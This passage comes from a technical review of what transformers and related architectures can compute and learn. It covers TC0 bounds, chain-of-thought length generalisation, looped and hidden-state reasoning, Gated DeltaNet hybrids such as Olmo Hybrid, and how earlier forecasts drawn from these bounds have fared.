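Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, ask whether a model that has learned to write chains of thought for short problems will also write correct ones for long problems. They extend C-RASP to programs that write one token at a time, and prove that if such a program uses a fixed set of symbols to solve a yes-or-no problem, the problem is in TC0. So with a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee of length generalisation covers no yes-or-no problems outside TC0, even though writing out steps lets the architecture compute far more.

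In the cups task, a model that has written 500 arrangements must next find the 501st swap in the prompt. If the same few symbols keep recurring, the model can identify that swap only by its position, and transformers are bad at finding things by position at lengths they were not trained on. To imitate a Turing machine, a model must also find what the machine last wrote in a given cell, which resembles the last-symbol task in the table above.

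Kraus and colleagues remove both obstacles by changing what the model reads and writes. They give every position in the input its own label, called a signpost token, which the model repeats when it refers to that position. The chain also records each change to a value instead of the value itself. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. The model can work this out by comparing the two counts, without knowing which change came last. With an unlimited supply of labels, a model using these chains can simulate any Turing machine and still generalise to greater lengths, and the chains are only a constant factor longer than the computation.

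To test this, they trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters on problems of up to length 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. The models failed to solve parity beyond the training length with an ordinary chain, but handled twice that length with a chain designed for C-RASP. That chain alternates the words "even" and "odd" until it has one more word than there are 1s in the input, and its last word is the answer. On the five-object task, the model handled 1.7 times the training length with signposts alone, and adding a record of changes improved it further. These results are for the best three training runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems, so a typical run would probably do worse.

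Similar changes helped three open-weight language models from 2024 and early 2025 without further training. Numbering the items generally improved their accuracy on the five-object task and on Boolean formulas, with larger gains on longer inputs. When comments in the code recorded each change to a variable, the models were also much better at giving its final value without reasoning.

The negative theorem shows that, for a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner keeps failing on test problems sufficiently longer than the training problems, but they may have to be far more than twice as long. A real model also has a limited context window, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a label for every second position in it would be enough. Other positive results rely on similar labels. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies models trained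 by gradient descent, and according to Kraus and colleagues its guarantee for tracking permutations needs a set of step labels that grows with the problem. The evidence therefore supports a forecast of failure on longer problems for chains in a poor format, but not for chains in general.

### What deeper reasoning costs to train

Developers can also train on longer problems directly, so it matters how much training that takes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* using artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties, then gives four statements, and the model has to find the one that follows from the facts and rules. The puzzle generator builds a proof for each statement, then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each. The depth D is the number of layers of inference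 in the proof.

Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the training rewarded only a correct final answer in the required format. They recorded the number of training steps T that it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new puzzles, and found that T grew in proportion to D^γ. The exponent γ depended on which logical words the rules could contain. (Wang and colleagues call this the "expressiveness" of the logic, which is unrelated to the expressivity of an architecture.)

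| Words allowed in the rules | Deepest proofs trained | γ for training steps | γ for computing operations | Gain in depth from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | 96 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 4.9 times |
| The above and "and" | 28 | 1.67 | 2.26 | 2.8 times |
| The above and "not" | 28 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 2.8 times |
| The above and "or" | 20 | 2.11 | 2.62 | 2.4 times |
| The above and "for all" | 14 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 2.1 times |

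The exponents for computing operations are higher because deeper puzzles also need longer prompts and answers. The last column follows from the exponents, assuming the trend continues.

The first two rows correspond to problems whose complexity class is known. Reasoning with simple if–then rules amounts to finding a route through one-way streets, which is NL-complete. Allowing "and" in the conditions gives the P-complete rule problem. The exponent increases most between these two rows. This fits the theory, but the puzzles are much easier than the worst cases of either problem, so the match may be a coincidence.

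A power law fitted the data better than exponential growth in all five logics. The exponents ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter model, and for the three logics that Wang and colleagues tried on a model from another family. The exponent also depended strongly on the training puzzles. In the logic with "and", it was 1.33 when the puzzles became deeper as training went on, 1.70 when all depths were mixed from the start, and 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest puzzles.

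Wang and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in long reasoning are not fundamental to the transformer. No TC0 bound rules out long reasoning when the model writes a chain of thought, and the results show that training can extend the depth at which the model reasons, while the amount of training needed grows moderately. But most of the exponents come from a single training run at each depth. In the most expressive logic, the depths run only from 4 to 14, a short range from which to extrapolate, and nobody has repeated the experiment on much larger models.

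The training also did not produce a method that works at every depth. In the richest logic, models trained to depths 12 and 14 did no better than guessing on puzzles about three times as deep. The work on length generalisation would lead us to expect this kind of failure, and it means that developers have to train again for each increase in depth.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims that a model's number of layers and the length of its vectors set a maximum reasoning depth that no training can raise. For the 12 architectures measured, this maximum was between 19 and 31. The claim is hard to reconcile with the results above. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to 90 per cent accuracy on if–then puzzles with proofs up to 96 layers deep, without changing its architecture. The two studies may count depth differently, but a forecaster should not treat the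 thesis's figures as a general ceiling.

### Which theory predicts better

Learnability theory has predicted the behaviour of trained transformers better than expressivity theory has, at least for tasks inside TC0. C-RASP separated successes from failures in tests where the TC0 bound could not. Sensitivity explains why parity is harder to learn than majority, even though a transformer can compute both in one forward pass.

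The two kinds of theory differ most over chains of thought. Expressivity results show that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle solve every problem in P, while the C-RASP guarantee does not extend beyond TC0 unless the model has enough labels. Experiments with small models support the more pessimistic view for ordinary chains, but also show that a better format can help considerably.

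Theories of learning can also conflict with each other. One example is the task of checking whether the last non-blank symbol in a string is a "b". In a random string, the answer almost always depends only on the last few symbols, so the task has low average sensitivity and Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts no difficulty. But the task has no C-RASP program, and transformers did fail to generalize to longer strings. Sensitivity is more useful for judging whether a model can fit a task at a given length, and C-RASP for judging whether it will still work at greater lengths.

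Expressivity bounds last longer than forecasts based on learnability because they hold regardless of the training data. A new chain format, denser guidance or a better order of examples can overturn a learnability forecast, so it should specify the assumed training method. For example, it is reasonable to predict from this evidence that models trained on ordinary chains of up to 1,000 steps will fail at 10,000, but not that models will never manage 10,000 steps.

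## Allowing for changes in the architecture

An expressivity forecast should specify the architecture, just as a learnability forecast should specify the training method. A bound on the standard transformer limits future models only if developers keep building standard transformers. There are several known ways to change the design, but only some of them lift the one-pass limit.

The table lists what a model of fixed size can compute after each change, assuming logarithmic precision. TC1 is defined like TC0, except that the depth of the circuits may grow like log n. For TC2 the depth may grow like (log n)², and so on for higher powers. TC1 contains NL, so it includes the problems about the cups and the one-way streets.

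| Change | What the model can compute | Can it track five cups, if TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Exactly TC0 | No |
| Filler tokens and about log n repetitions of some layers | Exactly TC1 | Yes |
| Filler tokens and about (log n)^d repetitions | Exactly TC^d | Yes |
| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| About log n steps of hidden-state reasoning, with vectors that grow with the input | Exactly TC1 | Yes |
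| Mamba layers, with or without attention | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| Attention, DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and filler tokens | All of NC1 and a little more | Yes |

### Filler tokens add width

Filler tokens don't add layers, so TC0 remains the upper bound. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows how a transformer can reach that bound by using the tokens as storage. Every TC0 problem can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "for some position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables and the input has n positions, the model uses about n^k filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. The number of layers depends only on the formula. For example, to check whether a list contains two equal numbers, the model uses one token per pair. Each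 token checks its pair, and an attention head then counts the matches.

This takes a lot of filler. For a list of 1,000 items, two variables need a million tokens and three need a billion.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches the same class by simulating a circuit directly. Each filler token stands for a gate or a wire. One transformer layer copies the values of the gates to the wires, and the next combines them at the following gates. The paper also proves that filler lets a constant-precision transformer solve more problems if the weights may differ for each input length. Without filler, circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the model, and some AC0 problems need larger circuits than that. Nobody has proved the same at logarithmic precision, because the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too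 weak.

Models do not easily learn to use this width in training. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits, and no version did better than guessing when training scored only the final answer. They then added hints. In models with filler, the filler token in place j also had to output whether the string contained at least j 1s. For models without filler, the hint was the running parity after each bit. With these hints, models with filler did better on long strings than models without it, whose accuracy fell to the guessing rate by 100 bits. Because the hints differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of filler. Gemini 3 Pro's gains from filler in Greenblatt's tests suggest that large models can learn to use some filler without such hints.

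### Repeated layers add depth

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times. This adds depth without adding parameters. If the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input, the TC0 proof no longer applies.

The upper bound holds because each repetition adds constant depth to the equivalent circuit, so (log n)^d repetitions give a circuit whose depth grows like (log n)^d. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves the converse, that a looped transformer with filler can solve every problem in TC^d, in four steps.

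1. A fixed-depth transformer with filler can compute everything in TC0, so it can carry out very simple translations from one problem to another.

2. With about log n repetitions, a transformer can find routes through one-way streets. Every NL problem has a very simple translation into this one, so the model can now solve all of NL.

3. NL contains L. The model can therefore also carry out translations that need logarithmic memory, such as writing out the circuit that solves a given problem at the current input length.

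4. It then evaluates that circuit, using a fixed number of repetitions for each layer of gates.

For an input of a million tokens, a model needs 20 repetitions to reach TC1, 400 to reach TC2 and 8,000 to reach TC3, up to constant factors. Twenty repetitions look practical, and TC1 includes checking sentences against any fixed context-free grammar, as well as the problems with the cups and the one-way streets.

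### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also reason step by step without writing words. In a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, instead of first turning it into a token as an ordinary model would. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares Coconut and looped transformers with written chains of thought.

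A computation can be represented as a network of small operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. A written chain records one result per token, while a hidden-state model can hold many results at once and needs only as many steps as this network of operations has layers. Combining 1,024 moves of the cups in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only 10 rounds.

Hidden-state reasoning with (log n)^k steps can solve exactly the problems in TC^k. A written chain of the same length can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), because a constant-depth circuit can simulate the generation of any log n consecutive tokens, as Li and colleagues showed. If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, hidden-state reasoning is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

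The comparison favours hidden reasoning in two ways. The proof allows vectors that grow polynomially with the input and a different model for each input length, but a real model has vectors of fixed size. Each loop also recomputes every position, whereas writing a token adds only one position to compute. Xu and Sato reply that waiting time is what matters, and that a loop and a written token take similar time because generating a token leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

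Their experiments with small looped transformers fit the theory fairly well.

| Task and size | Looped, 4 repetitions | Looped, 8 repetitions | Chain, 32 tokens | Chain, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 moves of the cup type | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a route among 32 places | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
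| Computing the edit distance of two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

On the first task, accuracy was 0.8 per cent with four repetitions, about the same as guessing among 120 arrangements, and 100 per cent with six. Combining 64 moves in pairs takes six rounds, but only even numbers of repetitions were tried, so five might also have been enough. The chain of 32 tokens worked too, although it has room for only half of the intermediate results. The models of He and colleagues failed completely with chains shortened in this way, so better training can apparently make shorter chains work.

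Written chains do have one theoretical advantage over hidden-state reasoning. A model that writes tokens can pick at random among the likely ones, so it can run randomised algorithms, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by sampling. Xu and Sato prove that hidden-state reasoning cannot match this on some problems, if some of these randomised approximation methods have no efficient deterministic equivalent. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because many complexity theorists expect deterministic equivalents to exist, and a developer could also feed random numbers into the hidden-state model.

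### Why Mamba stays in TC0

Linear recurrent layers drop the nonlinear function that makes older recurrent networks slow to train. Such a layer keeps a state and updates it at each token by multiplying it by something and adding something else. Mamba, one of the best-known designs, multiplies each entry h of its state by a single number that depends on the current token:

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t.

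Writing this out for a whole text gives

h_n = b_n + a_n · b_(n−1) + a_n · a_(n−1) · b_(n−2) + …

Every term is a product of ordinary numbers. A TC0 circuit can compute all these products in parallel and then add them, so the whole layer is in TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved this in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. A model that combines such layers with attention is also in TC0, because it stacks a fixed number of TC0 components.

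If the layer instead multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the token and mixes the entries, the output depends on a product of n matrices, in which order matters. Since a matrix can represent any rearrangement of five cups, computing such products is at least as hard as the cup problem.

Developers can still train the layer in parallel by combining neighbouring matrices in pairs. Such layers come close to a counterexample to the parallelism tradeoff, because developers can train them at scale and they can still solve problems outside TC0 if the usual conjecture is true.

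### How DeltaNet swaps two values

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent layer of this second type. Its state S is a matrix that works as a small memory, storing values v under keys k. *Olmo Hybrid*, by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, uses a version called Gated DeltaNet, with the update

S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, each key has length one, and α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1. The number α_t lets old content fade. The original design had β_t where this one has 2β_t, and the layer can swap only with that factor of two.

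If a state has two entries, x and y, and the key is k = (1, −1)/√2, the part of the state along the key is the difference between x and y. With β = 1 and α = 1, the original design multiplies the state by I − kkᵀ, the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½). This erases the difference and sets both entries to the average of x and y, so the state no longer shows which value was in which entry. The extended design multiplies the state by I − 2kkᵀ, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This reverses the difference, which swaps x and y.

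An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction it does not turn. The original factor along the key, 1 − β, is between 0 and 1, so the layer can only shrink the part of the state that lies along it. The extended factor, 1 − 2β, can go down to −1, which is why the extension is called allowing negative eigenvalues. For the cups, the state holds five values, and the layer swaps cups i and j by using a key with 1/√2 in place i and −1/√2 in place j. One such layer can follow swaps for as long as its arithmetic is accurate enough. An exact swap needs β to be exactly 1, the upper end of its range, so a trained layer will usually swap only approximately.

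A recurrent layer, however, has to carry everything it may need later in a state of fixed size, so it cannot look up an arbitrary item in a list that holds more information than the state. The proof of this limit does not rely on an unproved assumption, whereas the proof of the transformer's limit on tracking assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1. At a context of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer of the size used in Olmo 3 7B stores 512 MiB, while the Gated DeltaNet layer that *Olmo Hybrid* tests stores about 1 MiB.

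### Combining the two kinds of layer

Because attention is good at recall and DeltaNet is good at tracking, a hybrid of the two can do tasks that neither can do alone. One such task is the program described earlier, which swaps five variables that point into a list of bits. A hybrid can track the swaps and then look up the bit, or look up all five bits and then track the swaps. With filler tokens, attention can also translate any problem in NC1 into a cup problem, following Barrington's theorem, and the DeltaNet layers can then solve it.

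*Olmo Hybrid* tests this on short pieces of artificial code, using four-layer models of the same width. The table gives the results at the greatest length for each model's best run.

| Model | Tracking 128 updates (guessing: 20%) | Recall from 128 bits (guessing: 50%) | Both together (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | 57% |
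| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |

The results fit the theory's prediction, but the bound does not explain all of them. The transformer was right only 51 per cent of the time after four updates and 28 per cent after eight. In the experiments of He and colleagues, a transformer with the same number of layers tracked about 30 moves. Most of the transformer's failure here must therefore come from training, so the architectural gap is narrower than it appears in the table. DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did better at shorter lengths. It was still 97 per cent right after 16 updates, and the corresponding hybrid was 96 per cent right after 64.

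### A test at 7 billion parameters

Whether any of this matters for ordinary language is a harder question, and *Olmo Hybrid* offers the best controlled evidence so far. The researchers started with Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to nearby tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept the rest of the design and the training nearly the same, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3 7B.

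The hybrid matched the transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens. It reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the hybrid used less compute by similar percentages.

At the end of the main training run, the hybrid was ahead by about 4 points on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, but behind by 2.5 points on code. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in every group of tests, though its lead was smallest on code, at 0.8 points. The code results fit poorly with an explanation based on expressivity, because tracking a program's variables is the theory's main example of something the hybrid can do and the transformer can't.

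Results from later in training were also mixed. After the researchers trained both models to write long chains of thought, the hybrid did better than the transformer on MMLU (80.5 per cent to 74.9) but worse on the 2025 AIME problems (55.2 per cent to 57.6). They suspect the training examples, which they had chosen for the transformer, suited the hybrid less well.

### What the scaling laws show

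A single pair of models cannot show whether an advantage will last as models grow. The same researchers therefore trained small transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text for each size. They fitted the usual formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B measure how much loss a small model and limited training text add, and the exponents determine how fast that added loss shrinks as the model and data grow. (The exponent α is unrelated to the α used for DeltaNet's fading factor.)

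When the researchers fitted separate exponents for each architecture, the estimates were too uncertain to tell apart. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for all three architectures and refitted the other numbers. This gave B = 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with 95 per cent intervals that do not overlap. The values of A were too close to separate.

A difference of 12 per cent in B sounds small, but it corresponds to a much larger difference in data, because the exponent is small. If everything else is equal, the hybrid needs fewer tokens by a factor of

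(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77.

*Olmo Hybrid* uses the fit with free exponents to project token savings that rise from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. The measured saving at 7 billion parameters is roughly in line with this. It was 35 per cent fewer tokens for the same loss on web text, a factor of 1.54, compared with a projected 1.68.

The projections are much less certain than they look. The interval at 70 billion parameters runs from 0.71 to 5.81, and a value below 1 would mean that the hybrid needs more data than the transformer. Of the six projected sizes, only 3 billion has an interval entirely above 1. There is good evidence that the hybrid saves some data, but only weak evidence that the saving grows with size.

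### How an inexpressible task could raise the cost of all training

It isn't obvious why the ability to track swaps should help a model learn from web text. *Olmo Hybrid* proposes an explanation based on the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats language modelling as a very large number of separate tasks.

1. Rank the tasks by how common they are. Each token uses exactly one task, and the task of rank k accounts for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)), for some a above zero. A few tasks are very common and most are rare.

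2. A token has loss L₀ if the model has not learned its task, and L₀ − Δ if it has.

3. The model learns a task once it has seen T tokens that use it. After D tokens in total, it has therefore learned the tasks up to a rank K that is proportional to (D/T)^(1/(a+1)).

4. The tasks beyond rank K account for a share of tokens proportional to K^(−a). The loss that more data could still remove is Δ times this share, so it is proportional to Δ · (T/D)^β, with β = a/(a+1). This is the term B/D^β in the scaling law.

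5. Now suppose that the architecture cannot express a share ε of the tasks, spread evenly over the ranks. The model can still approximate them by memorising the common cases. That takes T′ tokens, at least as many as T, and lowers the loss by Δ′, at most as much as Δ. Applying step 4 to both groups makes B proportional to (1 − ε) · Δ · T^β + ε · Δ′ · T′^β.

6. With unlimited data, the model learns every task as well as it can, and the loss falls to E = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′.

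A less expressive architecture has a larger ε, which can raise B and E but leaves the exponent β unchanged. A similar argument applies to parameters, because memorising takes up capacity that the network could have used for other tasks. In this model, a more expressive architecture can therefore help even with tasks that the old architecture could already do.

The fitted laws match one version of this account, in which models can learn inexpressible tasks fully (Δ′ = Δ) but need more examples. If the hybrid can express every task, and the transformer needs 100 times as many examples to learn a task it can't express, then about 8 per cent of all tasks would have to be inexpressible for the transformer to account for the difference in B. If it needs 1,000 times as many, the share would still be about 4 per cent. These shares seem high for web text, if the tasks in question are things like tracking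 shuffled objects over long distances. The calculation also assumes that inexpressible tasks are as common among frequent tasks as among rare ones, which seems doubtful. The researchers warn against reading much into the model's exact quantities.

### The evidence against this explanation

The most direct test is to remove only the negative eigenvalues. Without them, the hybrid could no longer track long sequences in the artificial tasks, but this made almost no difference to ordinary language modelling. *Olmo Hybrid* measures performance on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte, where lower is better. At the largest size in the scaling study, the transformer scored 0.682, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues 0.669 and the hybrid without them 0.667.

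So the result was the same whether or not the model had the skill that the theory is about. One way to save the theory is to suppose that Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues solves some NC1-complete problem by another route, which it might, since nobody knows whether it stays in TC0. But then the explanation needs some other inexpressible task, and nobody has identified one.

Hybrids with Mamba layers give mixed evidence on whether hybrids do better because they leave TC0. They are provably in TC0, yet they beat the transformer at six of the seven sizes, which shows that mixing in recurrent layers helps for reasons unrelated to leaving TC0. At the largest size they fell behind it, with 0.698 bits per byte, and the DeltaNet hybrids did better at every size, as the theory would suggest. The models were not equally large, though. At the nominal size of 1 billion parameters, the DeltaNet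 hybrid had 16 per cent more parameters than the transformer, and the Mamba hybrid had 8 per cent more. Training stability could also explain the hybrids' advantage, since the 7-billion-parameter hybrid had far fewer sudden jumps in its gradients than Olmo 3 did.

The irreducible loss, E, doesn't support a permanent penalty either. If transformers could never learn some common tasks, their E should be higher than the hybrid's. It was higher with free exponents (1.65 versus 1.60) but lower with fixed exponents (1.55 versus 1.58). Neither difference means much, because the intervals for the free estimates are several times wider than the gap.

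### A hard limit that looks like a discount

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a hybrid can track the cups at every length and a transformer cannot. In the scaling study, though, the transformer needed only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much training text as the hybrid, whatever the cause. If other improvements halve the cost of training a given model every year, that difference equals about 5 to 11 months of progress. A forecaster should expect transformers' loss curves to run somewhat behind those of a better architecture, with the same slope, rather than flatten out because of the bound.

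However, a rare failure barely changes the average loss. If one token in a million depends on tracking a long shuffle, and the model's loss on each of those tokens is 2 higher than it should be, the average rises by 0.000002, which is too small for any scaling law to reveal. A model might therefore follow its predicted curve perfectly and never learn the task. Forecasts about a particular hard task need to be made separately from forecasts about overall performance, because the bound can only support forecasts about the task.

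The chance of a redesign limits how far the proof can support the second kind of forecast. Suppose someone predicts that the leading models of a given year will fail to track long shuffles in one pass, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that those models will contain layers able to do it. The TC0 bound then applies in at most 60 per cent of cases, even if all the other conditions hold. The probability of a redesign deserves some thought, because developers have a separate reason to adopt recurrent layers, which use less memory on long texts.

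### Hybrid and looped models in use

Several well-known families of open models already mix attention with recurrent layers. The descriptions below come from *Olmo Hybrid*.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Known to go beyond TC0? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Open question |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | A DeltaNet variant without negative eigenvalues | Open question |
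| Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | No, it stays in TC0 |
| Falcon H1 (Technology Innovation Institute) | Mamba-2 | No, it stays in TC0 |
| Olmo Hybrid (Allen Institute for AI) | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Knowing that a model is a hybrid therefore tells us little about whether the bound applies to it. Of these models, only Olmo Hybrid has the extension that provably allows it to track the cups, and it is among the smallest. Adding the extension to the DeltaNet models would mean changing β to 2β in one formula and retraining them.

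GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, also uses a looped design, with repeated layers. Research on looped models is growing quickly. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) studies scaling laws for looped language models, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) covers their architecture, training and inference.

A looped model is exempt from the TC0 bound only if it can repeat its layers more times for longer inputs. If the developer sets a maximum of, say, eight passes, the model is a deeper transformer with shared weights, and the theorem still applies, though it may take longer inputs to make the model fail.

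## Forecasts made from these bounds, checked against events

Since 2022, researchers have made several forecasts from proven limits on what transformers can compute, and enough has happened to check most of them. Few of the forecasts named a task, an input length and a date, so checking them takes some interpretation. If a later model does something a forecast ruled out, the theorem still holds, but an assumption added to the theorem to make the forecast was wrong.

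### The remark about parallelism

When Merrill and Sabharwal published the TC0 bound in 2022, they predicted that "any massively scaled up model", transformer or not, would probably obey similar restrictions. They also concluded that transformers "are not Turing-complete in practice".

The prediction has held up fairly well for a single pass. Most large models still have a fixed number of parallel layers, and of the hybrids described earlier, only the small Olmo Hybrid can provably solve problems outside TC0, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. But developers also trained models to write long chains of thought, and the bound doesn't apply to those. The remark about scaling was tentative and too vague to be proved wrong, since it didn't include a task or date.

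### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplication, puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to make the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had seen but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

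They concluded that asking a model to write its solution step by step could not solve the underlying problem. The argument used no circuit bound, and the paper notes that transformers can in principle express all three tasks. It was about errors. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a wrong intermediate result turns into a right one with probability c. The chance s_n of being right after n steps is then

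s_n = (1 − ε − c) · s_(n−1) + c,

which approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. (Dziri and colleagues prove this as an upper bound, with c as the highest possible chance of recovery.) They took c to be far smaller than ε, because they counted only lucky recoveries. With ε at 1 per cent and c at 0.01 per cent, a long computation comes out right about 1 per cent of the time.

A model that checks its work need not get every step right. If it makes one error in 1,000 steps and has a one in ten chance of fixing an error at each later step, the same formula gives 99 per cent. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains before answering, which can change both rates, so this forecast about written steps was mostly wrong. The finding about larger sizes has held up better. The small model that Wang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles also did no better than guessing at about three times its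 training depth.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeats the largest-sum task with the algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still falls as the list gets longer, following the curve that accumulating small errors would produce. Dziri and colleagues were therefore right about how these models fail, but wrong about whether better models could postpone the failure.

Theorists soon offered bounds to explain the failures. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, wrote that one of their theorems "goes a long way towards explaining" them, and Chen and colleagues presented a lower bound as a theoretical justification for them. Neither bound covers multiplication. Peng and colleagues point out that multiplying numbers is a special case of evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete in general. But a special case of a hard problem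 need not be hard, and multiplication is in TC0.

### Putting two facts together

The main theorem of Peng and colleagues is about questions such as when Chopin's father was born, where the prompt says who the father was and gives his date of birth. They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably if

n log n > H(d + 1)p,

where n is the number of people in each table, H the number of heads, d the numbers per head and p the bits per number. An arbitrary table of n entries takes n log n bits to describe. A head passes on only a weighted sum of the entries and the total of the weights, which together have (d + 1)p bits.

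With 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. That is a realistic size, unlike the enormous lengths in some other theorems. But the theorem guarantees only that the layer gets some share of questions wrong, and this guaranteed share never exceeds one third, no matter how large the table is.

Peng and colleagues called composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture" and suspected that models with many layers share it, citing examples of language models failing on short prompts. Chen and colleagues later showed that three layers of modest size can chain two lookups, and by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra was chaining ten in a single pass without a mistake. The forecast failed because it extended a theorem about one layer to models with dozens of layers.

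The same paper proves that a one-layer model needs a chain of at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps to apply a function repeatedly. For a table with a million entries and the layer described above, that expression is about 4, and the proof multiplies it by 1/100, which gives a minimum of about 0.04 steps. The bound therefore puts no practical limit on chains. Peng and colleagues describe their complexity results as "mere warnings", which is a better guide to their use than the claim about the architecture.

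### A theorem about agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, made the strongest claim. A model with vectors of length d performs roughly N² · d operations on a prompt of N tokens. They say that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N. They add that agents cannot in general check each other's work on such tasks.

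The argument treats an answer as the product of a single forward pass, but the model makes one pass for every token it generates. This matters even for its first example, listing every string of a given length, because a longer list takes more passes.

Their second example, matrix multiplication, fails even for a single pass. Two n × n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so by their formula one pass performs about 4n⁴ · d operations, which is more than the n³ steps of the school method for every n. The depth of the computation doesn't rule it out either, because each entry of the result is a sum of products, which a TC0 circuit can compute.

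The claim about checking is also too broad. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that multiplying by random vectors can test a matrix product in about n² steps, fewer than the standard method needs to compute it. Sikka and Sikka's example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Doing this by exhaustive comparison means going through about 10^17 routes, but any other computer using that method would have to go through just as many.

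They do not believe reasoning models escape the limit, because each step still has bounded computation and the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. The first reason overlooks that repeating a bounded step can achieve more than a single step can. The second is sound for some tasks, but it depends on the size of the budget, which the theorem does not address. They also accept that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous software, can do more. Such systems include much of what developers call agents, so the paper's conclusion about agents does not follow from its theorem.

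### More sequential steps

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues put forward the serial scaling hypothesis and named the problems they had in mind: mathematical question answering, sequential decisions, the motion of many interacting bodies, and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to a local rule). They assume that some problems in P lie outside all of the classes TC0, TC1, TC2 and so on.

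Events have mostly matched the forecast. The large gains in reasoning came with longer chains of thought, and GPT-6 Astra repeats layers, which adds sequential steps within a single pass. But the forecast was not risky, because OpenAI's first reasoning model had been out for ten months when the paper appeared, and the paper counts the success of chain of thought among its evidence. Before Astra, single-pass ability also grew much faster than the number of layers, so models could improve more without extra depth than a strict reading of the hypothesis suggests.

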